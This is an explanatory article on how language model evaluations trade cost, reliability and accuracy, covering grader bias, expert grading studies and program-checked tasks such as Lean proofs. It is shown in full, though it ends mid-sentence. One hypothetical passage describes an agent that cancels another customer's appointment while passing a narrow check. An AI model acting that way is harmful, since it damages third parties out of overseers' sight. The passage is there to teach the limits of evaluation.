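# Cost, reliability and accuracy in measuring what language models can do

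## What cost, reliability and accuracy mean in a test of a language model

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that has learned to write by training on a very large amount of text. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, such as answer graduate-level chemistry questions, fix faulty software or find the termination clause in a contract. Developers evaluate a model many times while they build it and again before release. Companies look at the scores when they choose a product, and governments look at them to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network.

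Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has sought research proposals on the subject, uses "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how evaluators report the results. This broad definition is useful because each part costs money and can introduce error. Whoever pays for an evaluation wants it to be cheap enough to run often, repeatable enough to trust, and accurate about the model. These goals conflict, for reasons that are easiest to see in a single evaluation.

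### One evaluation in four steps

Take a team that wants to know how well a model reads commercial contracts. The team chooses tasks, runs the model on them, grades what comes back, and averages the grades into a score. (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about draft guidance from the American standards agency, sorts much the same activities into three stages.)

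Choosing tasks can be the most expensive step. Law students worked at length on CUAD, a real collection of 510 contracts for testing this skill, and experienced attorneys reviewed it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give its estimated cost as around $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. Chance affects the result because the team could have picked another 510 contracts, which would have been a little easier or harder. Systematic error arises when the tasks miss the skill, for example because the contracts are of a kind that the company rarely signs, or because the answers were in the model's training text, which evaluators call contamination. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that a team that has decided to grade by machine will lean towards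 skills that a machine can score easily, and may end up measuring a stand-in for the skill it cared about.

The cost of running the model is what the provider charges for the text it reads and writes. This is often low for short questions, but it can be high for an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of up to $2,829 for one run of a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) through GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants.

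Models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Evaluators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that some variation persists even at temperature zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests.

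Other choices at this step push every answer in the same direction. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, depend on the scaffold, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Switching scaffolds changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Some companies that host models also cut answers short or return error messages, and an evaluator who counts those as failures will consistently rate the model too low.

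An expert, a program check or a model judge then grades the answers. A program check is fixed code that compares an answer with a key or runs tests on it, and a model judge is a second language model that marks the first one's work. Grading can cost more than running the test. In PaperBench, an agent tries to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face puts the cost of running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model at about $8,000, and the cost of grading with o3-mini, a cheaper model, at $1,320. With o1 as the judge, grading would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600, twice as much as the run. Human graders are not always consistent, which adds random error. Graders of every kind also make systematic errors. For example, a model judge may favour long answers, or an answer key may reject "1/2" because its author wrote "0.5".

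Averaging the results costs almost no money, but it can still introduce errors. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores about 50%. If the team counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 87.5%, and a reader who mistakes this for the single-attempt score overestimates it by about 37.5 percentage points. Missing tasks can also distort an average. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested two of its 2025 models, because of trouble with the test environments. If the 23 missing problems were harder than the rest, the averages were too high.

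### Bias and variance

Accuracy is how close a score comes to the score that ideal, fully informed grading of the intended skill would give. Its enemy is bias, an error that points the same way each time and does not shrink as the team grades more items. Reliability is how little a score changes when somebody repeats the evaluation with other runs, tasks or graders. Its enemy is variance, the scatter from chance, which does shrink as the team adds items or runs. Cost is everything that a score consumes: writing tasks, running the model, grading, and waiting. (Papers in this field often write "accuracy" for the share of questions that a model gets right. "Pass rate" is a safer name for that share, since a measured pass rate can itself be inaccurate.)

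In everyday speech, people call a grader "unreliable" either for being inconsistent or for making the same mistake every time, but in the technical sense only the inconsistent grader is unreliable. Suppose one grader passes an essay before lunch and fails the same essay afterwards, while another always passes essays longer than a thousand words. More grades from the first grader help, because its errors tend to cancel out. More grades from the second repeat the mistake, so the team needs a better rubric (a written list of criteria), a different grader, or a measurement of how far off this one is.

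A short piece of algebra puts the two faults on one scale. Let θ be the true pass rate and S the score from one evaluation. The error S − θ has two parts: the distance from S to its own long-run average, and the distance from that average to θ. Square their sum and average over many repetitions. The cross term vanishes, because the first part averages out to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

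The square root of the total gives a typical size for the miss, in the same percentage points as the score.

For the variance there is a simple formula. If a grader marks n independent items pass or fail, and the pass rate is p, then the standard error (the typical distance that chance alone puts between a score and its long-run average) is

√(p(1−p)/n).

For an accuracy of p = 0.5 measured on n = 100 items, the standard error is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 400 items, and reducing it to 1.25 points takes 1,600.

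This gets expensive when the purpose is to tell two good models apart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a true gap of 3 points four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This figure applies when both models answer the same questions, and it rests on assumptions that he considers reasonable. Many tests are much smaller. GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, has 198. When Epoch AI ran one model on it with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, re-analyses one public ranking of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models are not statistically significant.

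Miller also separates two sources of variance. One is the luck of which questions the evaluator chose, and the other is the randomness in the model's answers to them. Asking the same questions again reduces only the second. In his worked case, where the model's chance of success runs evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, answering every question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. New questions reduce both kinds, but somebody has to write them. NIST has since used a statistical model to make a split of this kind for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, along with estimates of how hard each item is. (For agents that work for hours, repeated runs are a much larger expense.)

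The square-root formula assumes that items are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, against 0.44 from the simple formula. The formula is also unreliable for small tests. If a model gets all of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of evaluations and found that, on tests of 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other standard intervals (Wilson's, or a Bayesian one) for tests of fewer than a few hundred items. Most tests written by specialists are that small because each item costs so much.

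### Why more grading does not cure bias

All of this concerns variance, and an evaluator with enough money can make variance as small as they like. The grader's bias stays where it was. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show why for a judge that marks answers right or wrong. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge passes, and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it fails. A model with true pass rate θ then gets, on average, the score

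(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

The expression does not include the number of items. Suppose a judge fails 5% of right answers and passes 17% of wrong ones, and a model's true pass rate is 50%. Right answers that the judge passes add 47.5 percentage points to the model's score, and wrong answers that it passes add 8.5. The score is therefore 56%, apart from random scatter, whether the judge grades a hundred answers or a million.

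The bias also varies with a model's true pass rate, so subtracting a constant from every score would not correct it. With the same error rates, a model that truly passes 20% of the time scores 32.6%, nearly 13 points too high, while a model that truly passes 90% of the time scores 87.2%, almost 3 points too low. A true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 7.8. That figure assumes the judge makes mistakes at equal rates on both models' work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) treats the comparison of models as more fragile than the scoring of one, because this assumption may fail. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's style, it can rank the worse model higher.

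Adding judges improves accuracy to the extent that they make different mistakes, and copies of one model mostly make the same ones. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one, three and five copies of a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, voted on the cases in LLMBar, a test set for judges. The majority was correct 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time, so five times the spending raised accuracy by about two percentage points.

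### An illustrative budget

In this illustrative example, a team has $10,000 and a large stock of answers from one model, whose true pass rate is 50%. Experts charge $100 a grade, which pays for roughly an hour of a professional's time, a plausible allowance for long pieces of work such as those in OpenAI's GDPval test. We assume for now that experts make no systematic mistakes. The budget buys 100 grades, so the estimated pass rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

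The judge from the previous example costs 10 cents per answer, so it could mark 100,000 answers for $10,000. The standard error would fall below 0.2 points, but the estimate would still be off by 6 points, which makes it worse than the estimate from the hundred expert grades.

About 69 expert grades would have been equally accurate, because at that number the standard error equals the bias. Setting p(1−p)/n = 0.06² gives n = 0.25/0.0036, or about 69. The table gives the typical miss (the square root of the mean squared error) at several budgets.

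| Budget | Expert grades | Typical miss, experts | Judge grades | Typical miss, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 50 points | 1,000 | 6.2 points |
| $1,000 | 10 | 15.8 points | 10,000 | 6.0 points |
| $6,900 | 69 | 6.0 points | 69,000 | 6.0 points |
| $10,000 | 100 | 5.0 points | 100,000 | 6.0 points |
| $40,000 | 400 | 2.5 points | 400,000 | 6.0 points |

The judge is clearly the better buy for a team with little money, but nearly all of its benefit comes from the first $100 spent on it.

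The break-even point is inversely proportional to the square of the judge's bias. If the judge were off by 3 points, the experts would need 278 grades to match it, at a cost of about $27,800. If it were off by 1 point, they would need 2,500 grades, at a cost of $250,000. So whether a judge is good enough depends on its bias on these tasks and on how many expert grades the team could afford instead. Usually the team does not know the bias. To find it, the team needs experts to grade some of the same answers, and it can also use those grades to correct the judge's score.

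The example leaves out possible bias in the experts' grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, call human experts the gold standard but caution that human graders make errors. If experts share a blind spot, their grades will be biased too, and adding more experts with the same training will not remove the bias.

### Fixed and marginal costs

A price per grade doesn't include all the costs of a test. The team pays fixed costs once, to write the tasks, the rubric and the unit tests. It pays marginal costs again for each new model, mainly to run the model and grade its output.

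Dev and colleagues at the research organisation RAND paid people without special expertise $60 an hour to grade essays by school students. These graders took five hours to grade a batch of 47, at a cost of $300, while a model judge graded the same number in ten seconds for 19 cents. The model was also more accurate, as measured against expert grades. The researchers note that this comparison requires expert grades, which somebody has to pay for first if none are available. The 19 cents is a marginal cost and excludes the fixed cost of the expert grades, which earlier researchers had already covered.

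The cost of a test per model therefore depends on how many models it will be used on. Suppose a team can either spend $50,000 on tasks that a program then grades for free, or use tasks it already has and pay experts $10,000 to grade each model's answers. The two plans cost the same at five models. At 500 models, the program-graded tasks cost $100 per model. A developer may have that many models to test. The Pythia project released 154 snapshots from the training of each of 16 models, 2,464 in all, and Hugging Face cites an estimate that evaluating such snapshots can cost more than the training did. An outside auditor who tests three models a year would spend less in the first year by paying experts, $30,000 rather than $50,000.

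A test stops being informative when the best models all score near the top, and its developers then have to create a new one. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* makes this point about the older style of test, which used short, text-only, easily graded questions, with GPQA as the typical example. There are several promising ways to replace this style of test, but the replacements take more time and money to create.

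### Where the aims conflict

Most evaluators therefore have to trade cost, reliability and accuracy against one another. Expert grading of realistic work comes closest to accuracy, but it is so expensive that n stays small and the variance large. Cheap grading allows a large n but often introduces bias. Short questions reduce every cost but may not test the skill that people care about. The trade-off gets harder as models improve. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) names realism and cost as two notable challenges in testing whether AI can do AI research, since realistic experiments use a great deal of computing power. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. Running a model with the same capability becomes much cheaper soon afterwards,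 so an evaluator could save money by waiting, but would learn about the capability late.

Nothing in logic forces the conflict. A proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, grades cheaply, gives the same verdict each time, and is right about whether the proof holds. Most work does not come with a checker like that. Evaluators have developed six main strategies for the rest, and each moves expense between the fixed and the marginal side:

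- Pay experts to grade, and accept a high marginal cost for every model.
- Keep to tasks that a program can check, so that most of the human effort goes into writing the tasks and the tests.
- Give the grading to a model judge, which costs pennies an answer once somebody has established how far to trust it.
- Let a judge grade everything and experts grade a small sample, then use the sample to correct the judge's score.
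- Ask fewer questions, after a fixed outlay on finding out which ones best tell models apart.
- Run cheap tests on every model and save expert studies for the cases that matter most. The UK's AI Security Institute does something close to this: UK AISI describes automated question-and-answer tests as its broadest and most rapid tool, and for a full assessment it always combines them with other methods, such as longer tasks or controlled trials.

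How well these strategies work depends largely on two open questions. The first is whether grading an answer is easier than producing it. If it isn't, a weak grader will miss a strong model's mistakes. The second is whether the large savings so far, most of which come from short questions, will carry over to tests of agents that work for hours.

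## The case for expert graders, and what their judgement costs

The most direct way to find out whether a model can do a lawyer's work is to have lawyers read what it produces. An answer key covers only the points its author thought of in advance. A lawyer can notice that a memo relies on a repealed statute, but also that the client could not act on its advice, or that no firm would send it out with that layout. Experts can also grade work that has no single right answer. Two good marketing plans for the same product may have little in common, but someone who has run campaigns can still tell which one a company should use.

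Cheaper methods also depend on experts, because a team needs expert grades to measure a model judge's bias. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) reports that model judges calibrated on experts' assessments of political content agreed with the experts' consensus about as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Uncalibrated frontier models did not reach that level through better prompts alone.

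### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, September 2025) relies on expert graders for its main results. It covers 44 occupations from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, it includes the occupations that consist mainly of computer work and whose workers earn the most in total, such as lawyers, nurses, film editors and industrial engineers.

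People from these occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal brief. The writers had at least four years' experience, 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task went through about five human reviews. The average task takes an expert seven hours, and a few take weeks. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and based its main results on these.

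To grade a model's output, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and reference files, then compares unlabelled pieces of work, some from models and some from a human professional. The expert decides which is better, or calls a tie, and records why. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the study, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

The experts' written reasons for their judgements support the case for using expert graders. Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort these reasons into types of failure. For GPT-5, factual errors appeared in 2.2% of samples, missing content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. An answer key that checked only facts would have missed most of these problems. The experts' comments also helped to fix the problems. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and a prompt that told the model to inspect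 its own pages removed the squares. The prompt also covered other formatting faults and raised GPT-5's win rate by about 5 points.

Experts can also judge how much a failure matters, whereas a win rate counts all losses equally. OpenAI asked a second group to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

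### The bill for one model

For its main results, OpenAI took three outputs from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, about what one person works in a year.

OpenAI paid its experts at least $40 an hour, so grading one model cost at least $79,000. A higher estimate uses the average time experts took to grade a task for the first time, which was 109 minutes, worth $86 at the median wage for the occupation. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Graders work faster once they know a task, so the hours are probably too high. But Patwardhan and colleagues say that median wages probably understate what such experienced people cost. For all seven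 models, the lower estimate comes to about $550,000 and the higher one to about $1.2 million.

By comparison, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks. At median wages, that time is worth $361. Doing all the tasks once takes about 1,480 hours and costs about $79,000. Grading one model therefore costs at least as much as the human work the model is compared with, and OpenAI has to pay for the grading again with every new model.

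Making nine comparisons per task improves precision, but by less than if all nine were independent. For a model near 50%, 1,980 independent comparisons would give a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the nine comparisons on a task always came out the same way, the standard error would be that of 220 comparisons, or 3.4 points. The actual standard error is somewhere in between. Adding tasks would help more, but each one takes a professional most of a day to write and solve, not counting the reviews.

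Teams with less money use fewer graders. Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale*, tested 23 models on mock papers for the final exam of the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification. One certified grader marked all 989 essay answers from one prompting method, and the team left out the other methods to control costs. The grader and a model judge gave the same mark about 70% of the time, but the grader's scores were 5.6 points higher on average. The judge ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first on these essays, while the grader ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. With only one human grader, it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from a lenient grader and how much from a harsh judge.

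### What 71% agreement means

GDPval has several experts per output, so its authors could measure how often they agree. They record each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If one grader gives the score H and another gives A, their agreement on that output is

1 − |H − A|.

Two graders score 1 for agreement if they pick the same side, 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and 0 if they pick opposite sides. Pairs of experts averaged 70.8% agreement. OpenAI also trained an automatic grader, which reached 65.7% agreement with the experts.

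The 5-point gap is larger than it sounds, because two graders choosing sides at random would reach 50% agreement. Ties raise this figure slightly. If each grader calls a tie with probability t and otherwise picks either side with equal chance, the expected agreement is (1 + t²)/2, which is 52% when a fifth of the verdicts are ties. Using 50% as the baseline, the experts are 20.8 points above chance and the automatic grader is 15.7 points above it. So the automatic grader achieves about three quarters of the agreement beyond chance that a second expert would.

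Chance agreement is higher still when one side nearly always wins. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work to the human's 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders choosing at random, but each picking the human's work 87.5% of the time, would agree on 78% of comparisons. This may partly explain why agreement in GDPval was highest for the weakest models. High agreement on a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a grader can judge a strong one.

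A simple model turns the agreement rates into error rates. Suppose that every comparison has a right verdict, that there are no ties, and that each expert finds the right verdict with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708,

which gives a ≈ 0.82. To agree with such experts 65.7% of the time, the automatic grader must be right about 74% of the time. On these assumptions an expert picks the worse piece of work in 18% of comparisons, and the automatic grader does so in 26%. Even a perfect grader would agree with a single expert only 82% of the time.

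The automatic grader does worse than its average in some cases. OpenAI built it on GPT-5, and its verdicts followed the experts' less closely on the output of capable OpenAI models. Model judges often favour their own answers. The lower agreement is a problem for a developer comparing new versions of its own model. The 65.7% also leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not handle reliably. Some needed internet access, three needed programming languages other than Python, and others caused problems with fonts or with sounds other than speech. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the automatic grader a full substitute.

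### How much experts disagree

The main objection to expert grading is that experts often disagree. When OpenAI's second group of experts reviewed the work that GPT-5 had lost with, they judged GPT-5's version to be better in 23% of their ratings.

Expert markers disagreed about grades long before language models existed. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, cite a 1997 study of British psychology degrees in which the correlation between two markers' grades on a compulsory unit ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. An earlier study of exam answers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. The correlation can be far lower in newer studies. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), sixteen experts rated business advice from models, and the average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.158.

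Some ways of counting agreement make it look better than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers, and at least two of them agreed 92% of the time. But Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Two of three people can easily agree by chance, and on a yes-or-no question at least two always will.

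For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) at Sovrano AI had 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management write 413 questions based on cases from their own careers. Six frontier models answered them. Two experts then graded each answer without knowing which model had written it. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, went through a checklist of five to ten points, and ranked the six answers to each question. Grading one question's answers took an expert about five hours, so all the grading took over 4,000 hours, or nearly 700 per model.

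Arnal and colleagues compared two experts' rankings using Kendall's τ. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs of answers that both experts put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For overall preference, τ was 0.34, which means that two experts agreed on the order of about 67% of pairs. This is close to the agreement in GDPval, although the tasks and method were different. For rankings derived from the checklist, τ was 0.43, which means that they agreed on just over 71% of pairs.

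Despite this, the ranking of the models was stable. About 150 questions would have been enough to separate each model from the next with high statistical confidence. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same order, except that the harshest could not clearly separate the top two models. Even when two experts disagree on a third of individual comparisons, the average over hundreds of questions can still show which model is better.

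The absolute scores are harder to trust. Arnal and colleagues count a question as solved if the answer has an average quality score of at least 3 and meets at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the questions by this standard, while human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33. But the experts who wrote those answers had also written the questions and checklists, which gave them an advantage over the models. They had also rewritten each question, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met at most 60% of the question's checklist. Experts who grade blind can still introduce bias through the tasks they write.

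Expert studies are also hard to repeat. Arnal and colleagues acknowledge that a new group of graders would produce different numbers, and that testing newer models becomes less and less feasible once the original experts are no longer available. Redoing the whole study to add a seventh model would take at least another 4,000 hours, whereas the original graders could have added it in about 700.

### Several graders, training and adjudication

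The usual reply is to combine the verdicts of several graders. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had three people with a background in tax law grade models' answers to German university exam questions, one legal statement at a time. All three gave the same grade on only 3 of 20 statements. The intraclass correlation for a single grader was 0.367. This measure is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers.

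The averages were more consistent. Over 59 statements, the average human grade had a rank correlation of 0.718 with the grades from an automatic grader. That would be unlikely if the averages were mostly noise, although the study did not test directly whether a second panel would reach the same averages. A standard formula (Spearman and Brown's) predicts how reliable the average of k graders is when a single grader has reliability R:

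kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With R = 0.367, averaging the scores of three graders gives a reliability of 0.63, and averaging seven gives 0.80. Reaching 0.90 takes sixteen. The first few graders raise reliability a lot, but each further improvement is more expensive. Reliability also varies with the question. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which used economics tasks, the reliability of averaged human ratings ranged from 0.586 to 0.957.

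Combining verdicts also reduces bias. When experts choose between two pieces of work, their random mistakes add variance and also pull the win rate towards 50%. Suppose again that experts choose wrongly 18% of the time. A model that should win 30% of its comparisons then wins about 37%, and averaging more single verdicts doesn't correct this. If three experts vote on each comparison and the team counts only the majority verdict, the error rate falls to about 9% and the model wins about 33%.

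The team can start with two experts per output and call in a third only when the two disagree, which gives the same result as a majority of three. At GDPval's agreement rate, this takes about 2.3 experts per output instead of 3. For 220 tasks with three outputs each, the number of comparisons falls from 1,980 to about 1,510, but the team has to wait for the first two verdicts before it knows whether it needs a third.

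Training should help as well, since some disagreement comes from people reading the same criteria differently. GDPval's experts attended live training calls with example tasks and common errors, and OpenAI paid them for that time. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) describes experts rating conversations for skill in conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of calibration, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa (another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect) of 0.45 to 0.64.

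Asking experts a narrower question may help more. In EuroExec, two experts' scores had a correlation of 0.29 for general quality and 0.52 for the checklist. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (a kappa of 0.80) and much less on how far it endorsed the user's view (0.40). But a narrow checklist may leave out the overall judgement that the experts were hired to provide.

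Some designs also make it easier to change graders. In GDPval, every grader compares the model's work with the same human's work, so a harsh grader is likely to be harsh on both. A new group of graders could re-grade some of an older model's output to show how their standards differ from the first group's. Repeating a tenth of GDPval's comparisons for one older model would take about 200 hours.

If experts are so inconsistent, a team might prefer a model judge that agrees with them better than they agree with each other. Arnal and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4-Pro did this, with a τ of 0.47 to 0.51 with individual experts, against 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. But it exaggerated the differences between models, scoring the best and worst 1.8 points apart on average, while the experts scored them 1.1 points apart. *What Users Cannot See* cautions that a judge that closely matches the average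 of several experts has not necessarily outperformed them, because averaging removes each person's quirks and so makes the average easier to match than any one expert.

### When experts can guess who wrote the work

Blind grading only works if graders cannot tell whether a human or a particular model produced the work. OpenAI removed model names from the file names in GDPval but did not change the style of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues say that experts may have been able to guess the source.

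This could bias the scores, but the direction is unclear. An expert who fears for their job might mark down anything that looks machine-made, while an admirer of one company might favour its model.

Editing the work to hide its source is hard. Removing dashes and self-references is simple, but layout and tone are part of what the experts are grading, so a tool that made every document look alike would hide real differences in quality. An easier check is to ask graders to guess the source after they have given their verdicts. If those who guessed correctly gave different verdicts from those who didn't, the evaluator has reason to suspect that blinding has failed.

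### The supply of qualified graders

All of this depends on the team finding the experts. For GDPval, OpenAI advertised on sites such as LinkedIn and accepted about 10% of applicants. It needed people with experience in each of 44 occupations, a demanding but feasible search, since most of these occupations employ many people.

Finding expert graders gets harder as models improve, because evaluators then need harder tasks, which fewer people can write or grade. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of a few hundred very hard problems that reportedly took research mathematicians months to write. Esposito and Zhang argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) that many less skilled people cannot replace a few very skilled ones, because the less skilled mostly write questions that the best models can already answer. The skilled people they have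 in mind know their field deeply and know how AI models tend to fail, a combination few professionals have.

Their evidence on pay comes from micro1, a company that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. More than a thousand lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour from this work than from their main jobs. For the top quarter, ranked by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, the premium was 35% to 50%. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the premium for the hardest tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. Micro1 benefits commercially from the idea that expert judgement is scarce, and data from one platform may not represent the whole market. If a team did have to pay 50% above median wages, the higher estimate for grading one model on GDPval would rise from $170,000 to about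 $255,000.

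## The case for tasks a program can check

One way around the shortage of experts is to set only tasks that a program can grade. Someone writes code once to define a correct answer, and the program can then grade every new model at almost no cost. It always gives the same answer the same mark. If the code captures everything the task is meant to test, the grading is also fully accurate and adds neither bias nor variance to the score.

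### Checking a 17-million-line proof

Mathematical proof comes closest to this ideal. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, and reading it at five seconds a line for 2,000 hours a year would take almost twelve years. But it is written in Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a computer can check it.

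Volunteers certified the proof the next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

- The statement is the right one. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people repeated this on their own machines.
- The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared them.
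- Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, and two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

Checking the proof took little time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Since nobody had published a proof before, the model could not have reproduced one from its training text.

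Most of the human work came earlier, in building Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts Mathlib at 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors. Because the library already defines the objects involved, the Riemann hypothesis takes only two lines to state, and a mathematician who knows Lean can check them.

Other statements take far more checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of the Hodge conjecture. Stating it requires over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. Even a short statement can be wrong. One natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it would.

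A valid proof may also prove a different statement from the one readers expect. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who assumed "checked in Lean" meant "main result proved" would be wrong about 13% of the time.

### What simpler checks can express

Most tests use simpler checks, and each kind limits what an evaluator can ask.

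In multiple choice, the program compares one letter with a key. The right answer is among the options, so the model only has to identify it. The model can also guess. If it can answer 60% of four-option questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, it gets a quarter of those right and scores 70%. The evaluator can correct for blind guessing by subtracting the chance rate and rescaling: (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60. But if the model can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question and guesses between the other two, it scores 80%, and the same correction gives 73% instead of 60%.

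Answer matching requires the model to write the answer itself, as a number, a name or a date, so lucky guesses are rare. It only works for tasks with a single short answer, which excludes writing a legal memo or a marketing plan. The program also checks only the final answer, not the working, so a model gets full marks even if it makes two mistakes that cancel out.

Unit tests can express much more. They run the model's code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, so two programs that look completely different can both pass. But they check only how the code behaves on those inputs, and not, for example, whether another programmer could understand it or whether it duplicates a function the project already has.

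The evaluator also has to tell the model about every requirement the tests enforce. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a faster version of part of a software library for graphs. The prompt names the module, lists the features the agent can leave out, describes the hidden tests and requires a 5,000-fold speed-up. The problem is hard, but the agent doesn't have to work out what the user wants, which takes up much of an engineer's day.

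For work that is not code, a program can inspect the final state of a computer system. Suppose an agent has to move a customer's appointment in a booking system. When it finishes, the program looks in the database for the appointment at its new time. The agent can use any method, and the evaluator can test realistic office work without an expert. But the program checks only the records it was written to check. If the agent also cancelled another customer's appointment, it still passes unless the evaluator had the program compare the rest of the database too.

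Proof checkers can express the most because they cover every case, such as all whole numbers, while unit tests cover only a sample. But checking a proof does not show whether it is interesting or helps anyone understand the subject. The Lean and Mathlib communities leave it to mathematicians to explain the new ideas in the Riemann proof.

### Rejecting correct work and accepting bad work

A program that checks answers can make two kinds of mistake. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers and raises an error if the list is empty.

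If the test requires the error message to read "empty list", it rejects a function that does everything the task asked for but raises an error with the message "no data".

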